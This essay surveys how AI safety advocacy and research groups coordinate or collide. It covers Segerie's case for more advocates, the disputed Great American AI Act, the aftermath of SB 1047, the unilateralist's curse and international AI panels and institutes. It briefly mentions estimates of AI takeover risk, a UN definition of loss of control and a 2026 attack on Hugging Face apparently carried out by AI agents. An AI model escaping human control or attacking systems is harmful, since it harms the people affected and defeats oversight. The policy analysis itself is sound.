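Segerie bases his case partly on how little companies use existing knowledge. The safety organisation SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and the highest score he cites is 35 per cent, for Anthropic. A company that copied each competitor's best practice would have scored 59 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal without new research.

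Segerie also notes that of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission staff held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He says colleagues have often told him that somebody was already "covering" an institution, when one person had given a single talk there years earlier. Donors who try to avoid paying for the same work twice can make this worse. A second paper on a topic may be redundant, but an official who hears the same warning from three unconnected people is more likely to believe it.

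One of Segerie's statistics held up less well when a reader checked it. CeSIA had searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. The reader asked an AI model to look for the idea instead of the word, and it found 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added that figure to his post but, after rereading the most relevant submissions, maintained that fewer than 1 per cent described a threat to human survival.

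Readers also questioned whether existing practices are good enough to be worth fighting for. One doubted they would address even most of the problem, and another expected AI systems that keep learning after release to make many current tests obsolete. Segerie replied that reporting accidents and letting outsiders test models would produce the evidence needed to judge these practices, and that companies were unlikely to volunteer it.

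He considered several other objections:

- Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries that governments will act too early and make bad rules permanent. Segerie thinks this depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. If it is about as likely as not, waiting is the greater risk.
- Organisations that campaign may lose their invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. He accepts this, and would have some groups campaign while others advise.
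- A serious accident might persuade politicians faster than any advocate. He replies that people have to understand the danger beforehand, or they will not recognise the accident as a warning.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports him on the last point. Members of Congress cited it when they announced new bills, so it changed what politicians were willing to propose. But the Speaker of the House said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

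Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. According to Segerie's summary, he first put the risk at about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as it was, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19 per cent, which lowers the estimated relative reduction in risk from 84 to 58 per cent. The reduction depends heavily on how well governments carry out the agreement, and working that out takes research.

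Segerie wants at least one advocate for each researcher, and perhaps three. In the model above, that is right if β is between one-third and one. He also wants more research of particular kinds, such as studies of which arguments persuade officials. A commenter who works in policy advocacy described a Social Change Lab trial that tested how eleven possible harms from AI affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Job loss, the harm people mention first, was among the least effective. An advocate who knew this would use each meeting better, which is the effect β measures. The disagreement is therefore mainly about research that no advocate, company or official will use, rather than research in general.

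### A federal bill that divided people who wanted one

Groups that do not act together can leave work undone, and they can also get in each other's way when all of them are busy. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long and would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. This is called *preemption*, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

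Leicht describes the draft as a trade in which Congress would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, make it easier to enforce and strengthen the federal standards centre. In return, the industry would get the preemption it had long wanted.

The sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act gave different reasons for supporting it. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan said the draft would make the most powerful systems accountable and protect workers. Erin Houchin, a Republican, said 50 different sets of state laws would make America fall behind China.

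Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the main groups that lobby for AI safety in Washington, opposed the draft bill at once. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing "floor" of state protection into a "federal ceiling", according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. He argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress did nothing about technology.

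ARI had started its campaign before the draft was published. It launched a petition in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, in May. On Monday 1 June, three days before the draft came out, it announced advertisements asking her constituents to call her office (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Trahan had already said publicly that she was working on preemption, so ARI had reason to expect a bill. But by the time the public could weigh the safety provisions against the preemption, ARI had spent weeks telling voters that preemption was unacceptable.

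The advertisements focused on preemption and linked it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. As Leicht points out, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions.

The two sides also disagreed about which laws the draft would override. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would override state laws on what developers do before they release a model. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office named two California laws that would be affected, one on describing training data and the other on marking AI-generated content. But a statement in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* called the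 provision extremely broad and predicted that technology companies would use it in court against laws it was not meant to reach. Both claims could be true, since courts can interpret a law differently from its sponsors.

ARI had many allies. Demand Progress, which organised a letter against the draft, says more than 130 groups signed it, including a large trade union and environmental and consumer organisations. The letter, published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, called preemption the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping". It accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass those separately.

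Leicht thinks these alliances explain ARI's position. Child safety groups, unions and populists had helped defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. A safety group that accepted the trade would lose its allies. He also thinks ARI and similar groups were betting that public concern would grow and Congress would offer a better deal later.

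Leicht considers both choices reasonable but says they have a downside. A politician who cares about AI safety and is willing to compromise has now seen what happened to Trahan, and may decide to avoid the subject. He does not name anyone who has avoided it because of the campaign against her.

People who wanted a federal law on catastrophic risk needed preemption to attract votes, but people who had won state laws stood to lose their main achievement. Illinois enacted its audit requirement a month after the federal draft appeared. According to Trahan's office, the federal proposal would "federalize" that law, along with California's and New York's.

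It is much harder to show that the collision changed the outcome. Leicht liked the draft but admits that it would probably have failed anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Senator Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* lists ARI among the supporters of her own federal AI bill, so ARI was not objecting to federal law as such.

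The draft's sponsors split it up, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of it. The rules for the most powerful systems became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to WLRN, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Preemption remained in dispute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Republican state legislator from Utah objected at a debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was content for the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks, but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online.

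The bet on a better deal now looks stronger. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, Vedomosti reported.

But the bet has not succeeded yet. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, can veto any bill that Congress passes. Whether the delay was worth it also depends on when dangerous systems arrive.

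### What followed California's veto

The fight over California's SB 1047 had already shown how one campaign can affect groups that did not join it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Leicht claims that the backlash also hurt organisations that had not campaigned for the bill. If so, the groups behind it risked other organisations' reputations as well as their own. They had no practical way to ask all the others for permission, and the decision was not theirs alone, since both houses of the state legislature passed the bill. They also could not have known that the governor would veto it.

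The later effects were less damaging. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York followed with a similar law, and in 2026 Illinois added a requirement for the outside audits that California had dropped.

SB 1047 may have failed because its supporters asked for too much, in which case a modest bill in 2024 would have saved a year. Or it may have made the second bill look moderate and taught legislators about the subject. The order of events fits either account, but the three state laws that followed are evidence against treating SB 1047 as proof that ambitious campaigns backfire.

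### When one group acts alone

SB 1047 needed the support of a legislature. When an action needs nobody's support, the danger is that one group will go ahead despite the others' objections. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway, which made the others' restraint largely pointless.

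Groups that do not act together face the unilateralist's curse, the same danger that comes with sharing a sensitive document widely. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analysed it in 2016. It arises when several groups all want to do good and any of them could take a particular step alone. Each group estimates whether the step would help or harm, and each estimate contains some error. If every group acts on its own estimate, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is also the group most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

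Suppose the step is harmful, and each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. With five groups, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten, it is 65 per cent. With the 45 organisations on McAleese's list, it would be 99 per cent, even though each group's chance of error is still 10 per cent.

This calculation holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently, but many of them read the same papers, ask the same people for advice and depend on the same donors. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance that at least one acts would be 10 per cent however many groups there were. If ten groups shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be halfway between 10 and 65 per cent, or about 38 per cent. However, shared judgement is also dangerous, because when the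 groups are wrong, none of them will object.

The curse applies only if one group can act alone and others bear much of the harm. Publishing instructions for misusing a biological AI tool clearly qualifies. Holding an illegal protest or revealing what a minister said in private might also qualify. Proposing a bill usually does not, because many other people have to agree before it becomes law.

Acting alone can be a careful choice. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had signed an earlier call for limits on dangerous AI. The text named no specific risks, to avoid putting officials off. CeSIA asked for changes, spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, and then sent its own submission, which did name the risks. If officials disliked it, the damage would fall mostly on CeSIA's own reputation.

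Groups can reduce the danger by talking before they act, since the most optimistic one may learn what the others have noticed. Each group can also require stronger evidence before it acts. To keep the chance that at least one of ten independent groups errs at 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

A third option is to act only if most groups agree. With ten groups and the original 10 per cent chance of error, at least six would wrongly approve a harmful step about once in 7,000 cases. But the rule also blocks some beneficial steps. If each group has a 60 per cent chance of recognising that a step is beneficial, at least six of the ten will approve it only 63 per cent of the time. Without the rule, at least one group would almost certainly go ahead.

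The risk of one bad campaign is an old objection to expanding advocacy. When a 2022 LessWrong post urged people to move from technical research to efforts to gain more time for that research, readers replied that outreach backfires when people do it badly, and that they would do it badly. Segerie thinks the objection was reasonable then but no longer is, partly because AI policy has become partisan.

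Filling the gap that he and Green-Lowe describe could still make mistakes by groups acting alone more common. If 10 advocacy groups became 20, the chance that at least one took a harmful step would rise from 65 to 88 per cent on the same assumptions. Donors could avoid this increase by funding more staff at existing groups instead of founding new ones, but officials would then hear from fewer independent voices, and Segerie thinks independent voices are what persuade officials.

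## How much agreement is needed, and what coordination has been tried

Closer coordination might reduce gaps and collisions between groups, but Anton Leicht thinks American AI safety groups are already too much alike. In early 2025, he argued in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that when one of them fails, the rest suffer.

Leicht traces the similarity between the groups to how they started. A few donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy and for a time FTX, decided which organisations to fund. The organisations found staff through a few channels, such as 80,000 Hours and leading English-speaking universities, and when one design worked, people copied it elsewhere. As a result, most groups do some research, publicise it, brief policymakers on it, and comment on much the same issues. Leicht doesn't think anyone did anything wrong. In 2021 hardly anyone else took the subject seriously, and a small,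 united movement got a lot done.

The trouble began when AI became an ordinary political dispute. If one group allies with trade unions over job losses while another wants to advise security officials after an AI-assisted attack, the officials may distrust the second group because they think both belong to the same left-wing movement. Leicht compares this with climate politics, where extreme protests by Extinction Rebellion cause a backlash against some organisations known mainly for caring about the climate, but not against some with a more specific focus.

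He wants some safety groups to be openly right-wing, others openly left-wing, and some to work on a single subject such as AI agents. He would also separate jobs that most groups now combine. A campaigner may need to be outrageous, while a researcher needs both parties to believe the findings, so one organisation will struggle to do both jobs.

Leicht does not measure how similar the groups are, and other evidence is limited. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in April 2026 that the movement needed a broader base. Two anonymous readers told Transformer that the culture inside AI safety organisations was hostile to outsiders, and one of them said that people who did not share the pessimism were made to feel crazy. Their comments describe office culture, not policy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about the field, found no consensus on what mistakes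 the movement had made. People may therefore disagree a good deal in private while their organisations look alike from outside.

Political variety among groups also has to be genuine. One reader told Leicht that a small group could easily present itself as conservative while its staff kept in touch with friends on the other side. Leicht had already warned that such pretence is rarely believable, and later news stories about who set up Humans First support him.

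### The case for a single strategy

The best reply to Leicht is that political influence is scarce. Few legislators will spend much time on AI, and few lobbyists have the reputation to change legislators' minds. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that supporters of consolidation would expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and would argue that no Democrat can win against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. They would conclude that safety groups should join the existing alliance, put their money into one coherent effort and find the right person to press.

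Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, comes closest to this model. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth argues that many politicians are tired of the technology companies that oppose nearly all regulation, but will not offend such powerful people without getting something in return. A large rival fund gives these politicians another source of support, and might reassure them more than several small funds would.

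Public First Action also gets some of the benefits of variety. It is linked to three political action committees, one that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that supports both. A Republican candidate can therefore deal with a Republican committee, but a scandal at the parent organisation could still damage all three.

Leicht answers that extra money soon stops helping. A moderate amount can pay for finding a message that suits a politician and persuading them to care about AI. After that, most of the money goes into winning elections, and $19 million was not enough to win one for Alex Bores. Opponents can also often cancel the effect of a single large fund for a fraction of the cost. He accepts that donors who want a wider range of groups have to give up some control over them, because good political operatives will not take orders about tactics.

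### What five bets are worth

Leicht calls for "uncorrelated bets", meaning efforts that do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose five groups each try to get a safety law passed, and each has a 20 per cent chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent. If their results are perfectly correlated, perhaps because all five groups use the same argument and depend on the same ally, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is 20 per cent.

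The average number of successes is one in both cases. Variety lowers the chance that every group fails, but also the chance that several succeed at once. Real groups fall between these two cases. If the five succeeded or failed together half the time and were independent the other half, the chance of at least one success would be about 44 per cent.

The advantage disappears if a plan needs every part to work. It also has a downside if any one group's mistake can hurt everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

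| Outcome | Five independent groups | Five perfectly correlated groups |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success, with a 20% chance each | 67% | 20% |
| All five succeed, with a 20% chance each | 0.03% | 20% |
| At least one damaging mistake, with a 5% chance each | 23% | 5% |

These figures also assume that five groups can each have a 20 per cent chance without taking money or staff from one another. Suppose instead that the community must choose between putting all its resources into one campaign with a 20 per cent chance of success and dividing them equally among five independent campaigns. Dividing them makes at least one success more likely only if each campaign has more than about a 4.4 per cent chance. If the chance of success were proportional to resources, each would have a 4 per cent chance, and the chance of at least one success would be about 18 per cent, slightly lower than with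 the single campaign.

The argument depends on how quickly extra money stops helping. If the first million dollars achieves much more than the fifth, as Leicht believes, the community should spread its money. It should concentrate it when the minimum cost is high, as with hiring a lobbyist whom senators already trust, or when a campaign achieves nothing until it has 60 votes in the Senate. The community might sensibly try many messages and allies early on, then unite behind one bill when a vote is close. But groups that have spent years building separate identities may then be unwilling to unite.

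### Can a community be too fragmented and too alike?

The complaint about fragmentation is mostly about knowledge. Researchers leave drafts in private documents, use different terms and do not know who is working on what. Leicht's complaint is about the positions and methods of advocacy groups. A community can easily have both problems, since organisations that know little about one another's work can still send Congress similar letters.

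Newcomers who cannot see what others are doing tend to choose the same obvious project, as happened with the duplicated study of AI and biosecurity. Publicizing everyone's work would help them avoid this, but it might also encourage them to copy whichever group seemed most successful. Leicht describes the movement as intellectually deferent, which makes copying a real risk. An index of projects adds variety only if people use it to look for gaps and donors are willing to fund work that fills them.

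The two complaints conflict when they are about the same advocates. In 2025, a commenter from the French think tank CeSIA wrote under Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies that the AI safety movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea. A few months earlier, Leicht had described organisations acting in lockstep. They may have been describing different places, since CeSIA is French and Leicht was writing mainly about Washington. Groups could also favour different policies but present them in the same style to the same officials. Recording the positions of 30 groups on the same ten bills could test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

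Maas distinguishes between clarity, consensus and coherence. Most research needs no consensus, because two scholars with opposite theories can both learn something useful. Groups don't need consensus to try different messages either, but they do need coherence, or one group's success may undo another's. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a campaigner, recommends "supportive non-coordination", in which people work honestly on what they believe in and nobody has to pretend to be conservative or left-wing. This rule is attractive for a varied movement, but groups that do not coordinate may learn too late that they are in each other's way, so even coherence requires some advance notice of each other's plans.

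Coherence is also not enough when a decision needs many supporters, because they have to do more than avoid undermining one another. To pass a bill, for example, 60 senators have to vote for the same text, although their reasons can differ.

### Backing one policy for different reasons

Constitutional lawyers use the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about present harms from AI and people worried about its long-term effects use such agreements. They thought the method suited cases in which the dispute looks impossible to settle soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The best-known precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

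They suggested several subjects for agreement, including military AI and disinformation. For example, one person might support limits on AI-generated propaganda because it harms voters today, and another because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle more powerful AI badly. Lawmakers could adopt those limits without deciding which reason is right.

Stix and Maas assumed that a community has much more influence when it acts as a united front, and they supported this with historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading nanotechnology researchers entrenched a crude picture of their field and, in Stix and Maas's view, lost it a chance to influence policy. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences stayed united on concrete goals, built links with officials and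 Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Three selected cases cannot establish a general rule, and both superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty. Still, the opponents of anti-missile defences united around a specific aim, which is compatible with the variety Leicht wants in everything else.

The fight over state AI laws in 2025 shows what such an agreement can do. Republicans in Congress wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Child safety groups, unions, right-wing populists and AI safety groups opposed it. Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad", with members who in 2016 might have been at the Democratic convention or on the board of Breitbart News. They could work together without sharing each other's concerns, such as wages or an AI takeover. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates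 the alliance's strength, because by then a compromise had collapsed and the measure's supporters had given up on it.

Stix and Maas had warned that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. The alliance faced this problem in 2026, when the Great American AI Act offered safety rules in return for limits on state laws. The alliance's members had agreed to oppose a moratorium that offered them nothing, but had not agreed on what they would accept in exchange for one. People with different reasons for acting together can probably block a law more easily than they can pass one, since passing a law requires them to agree on specific provisions.

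The paper also warns that a quick agreement may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, or may settle on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement and changes nothing. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to name specific measures, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

### Literature reviews, vocabularies and a proposed standard

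Literature reviews are the easiest form of coordination, because writing one requires nobody's permission. Maas's reviews gave newcomers a guide to the research and its vocabulary as of 2023. However, nobody seems to have measured whether readers duplicate less work or have started to use the same terms. Reviews also start to go out of date once published, and the field has grown a great deal since 2023.

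Gwyn Glasser's *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* tries to turn such a review into a plan. Glasser's team listed every measure recommended in its sources and rewrote them at a similar level of detail, merging some and splitting others. They sorted the measures by purpose in three rounds, then drew arrows to show which measures depend on others. For example, people have to know how to make an AI system safe before anyone can require companies to do it.

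Below the three main goals, *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* has nine subgoals:

- develop the technical means to make AI safe
- establish best practices for doing so
- give regulators a view of what developers are doing
- increase government control of AI
- secure AI against bad actors
- give developers reasons to make their systems safe
- prepare society for disruption
- prepare society for catastrophe
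- take measures that support several of these aims at once.

Glasser models the list on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A government could check its laws against the list, find that it has done nothing about catastrophe, for example, and look up what experts recommend. Lobbyists could look for measures that researchers understand well but no government has adopted. This would help with orphaned policies, and a list that several countries shared might make their rules easier to reconcile.

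The standard is weaker as a strategy. It calls the goals a possible "theory of victory", but it does not say which a government should pursue first if it can manage only three, or how much safety each would provide. It also leaves open the details of each measure, which are often what people disagree about most. Someone who wants a licensing office and someone who wants a state-run AI project could both support "increase government control". Glasser planned to map how the measures affect one another and to test the list against real laws, which would make it more useful. No government appears to have adopted it.

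### Two scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report addresses disagreement about facts. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a large team of experts who summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. The report does not recommend policies, so countries that want different rules can still use the same account of the risks.

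The report also leaves some questions open. The 2026 edition found too little data to establish whether AI had so far helped cyberattackers or defenders more, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Agreeing that the answer is unknown is useful because it stops each side from claiming that science has settled the matter. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, was covering the report's release at a university in Kenya, which suggests that the report reaches well beyond the countries that build advanced AI. Laws that governments passed or changed because of the report are much harder to find.

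The United Nations now has its own panel, which Bengio leads with the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July 2026, it released a preliminary report on seven broad subjects, from the economy to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. This limits what any scientific summary can do, because people who agree on every known fact may still disagree about how much to do before they know the rest.

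The panel can also react quickly. Its September report to the General Assembly on AI agents discussed the July attack on Hugging Face. The panel defined "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Diplomats can use that definition without agreeing about superintelligence.

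Having one scientist lead both efforts should help keep them consistent, but it also makes them less independent. Leicht argues that experts who summarize a scientific consensus should keep their distance from campaigns, because opponents will otherwise dismiss them as "biased doomers". Bengio signed both the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. A hostile politician could cite those signatures to dismiss either report, though they don't make its evidence wrong.

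Events at the same General Assembly showed that governments can agree on the risks and still be far from agreeing on policy. More than 20 countries signed a letter saying that AI must remain under human control and asking governments to explore creating an international institution, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. But President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

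### Conferences and joint statements

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI there. The association aims to bring safety and ethics researchers together. A conference can introduce people who would never read each other's papers, and Roytburg and Miller recommend shared venues for that reason. But no public study seems to have tracked whether IASEAI's participants later wrote papers or drafted laws together.

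Joint statements reach more people and require less of them. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was a single sentence, so rival scientists and company executives could all sign it. It showed politicians that the concern was respectable, but it did not commit anyone to a policy.

More specific statements are harder to agree on. The CeSIA commenter thought that "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, were the best candidate for a coalition. Even rival countries want to avoid the worst outcomes, and most leading companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. But the commenter admitted that these limits were still too vague to apply. In September 2025, CeSIA and its partners publicly called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The letter that countries signed a year later fell far short of this, as it only proposed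 to explore an institution.

A letter about outside evaluators was much more specific. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they supported letting independent evaluators work inside their firms. Within days, more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

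Those conditions make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise. They also protect differences of opinion within a joint statement, which ought to appeal to Leicht. The letter is too recent to judge by its results, and similar plans have failed before. The Center for AI Safety cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to test each other's public models for risks.

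### The network of government AI institutes

Governments also need to know whether their tests of AI systems measure the same thing. If the British and Japanese AI safety institutes test a model differently, a company can quote whichever result it prefers. In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

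The network has produced more visible work than most attempts at coordination. Its members have run joint exercises, including one on testing models in different languages and one on testing AI agents. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to the results. In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers without a person judging each one. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that another language model often does the scoring, and that the guidance is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

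*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo), published just before the network's first meeting, advised it to seek agreement on safety practices, especially on what a company's safety framework should contain. Twenty months later, the members had agreed on how to run one kind of test but had not published a common view of what a company should do if its model fails.

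Choosing a technical subject probably helped keep the members together. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they took "safety" out of the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus that reflects the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name under President Trump. Officials can want accurate tests whether they see AI mainly as a danger or mainly as an industry, so the network is an incompletely theorized agreement in practice.

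In February 2026, the American standards agency described the San Diego outcome as a "preliminary consensus" and said its institute would continue to advocate for American interests in the network (NIST, 2026). As of July, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still reported unsolved problems in testing agents, the kind of system that had attacked Hugging Face that month.

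A large membership does not guarantee results. The same American agency runs a consortium that grew from about 200 organisations in 2024 to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or achievements. In 2026 the agency removed "safety" from the consortium's name too and gave it six task groups, whose subjects include testing and chemical and biological security.

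### Funders and coalitions

Unlike conferences and reviews, funders can pay for the work they want. A donor who supports 20 groups can see most of their plans, notice that nobody has drafted a particular bill, and offer a grant for it. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, has had the most opportunity to do this. Funders' power also helps explain the sameness Leicht complains about, because groups that need grants have a strong incentive to resemble previous recipients.

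Leicht thinks more variety among organisations would partly solve this problem. An organisation that calls itself an AI safety group can apply to only a few donors, but one that specialises in labour or national security can also approach donors who care about those subjects. He adds that nobody can just decide to have more funders, and that earlier attempts to find them did not go very well. In the meantime, he wants established philanthropies to look for founders and fund early research on political messages, so that a wider range of groups exists when more donors arrive.

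Coalitions have no such power over their members. Green-Lowe, who spent some time trying to coordinate American AI safety advocates, told the CeSIA commenter that this had been somewhat helpful, but that the groups had different funders, principles and interests. He found that telling them what everyone else was doing did not make them choose one task and move their staff to it.

This is one person's account, but his reasons are plausible. Suppose five groups learn at a meeting that nobody is drafting an insurance law for AI developers. One has promised its donor a report on chips, another thinks insurance would make dangerous AI look acceptable, and the other three each hope another group will do it. All five now know about the gap, but none of them drafts the law. A donor could pay one of them to write it, or the groups could agree in advance to take turns doing work that none of them wants.
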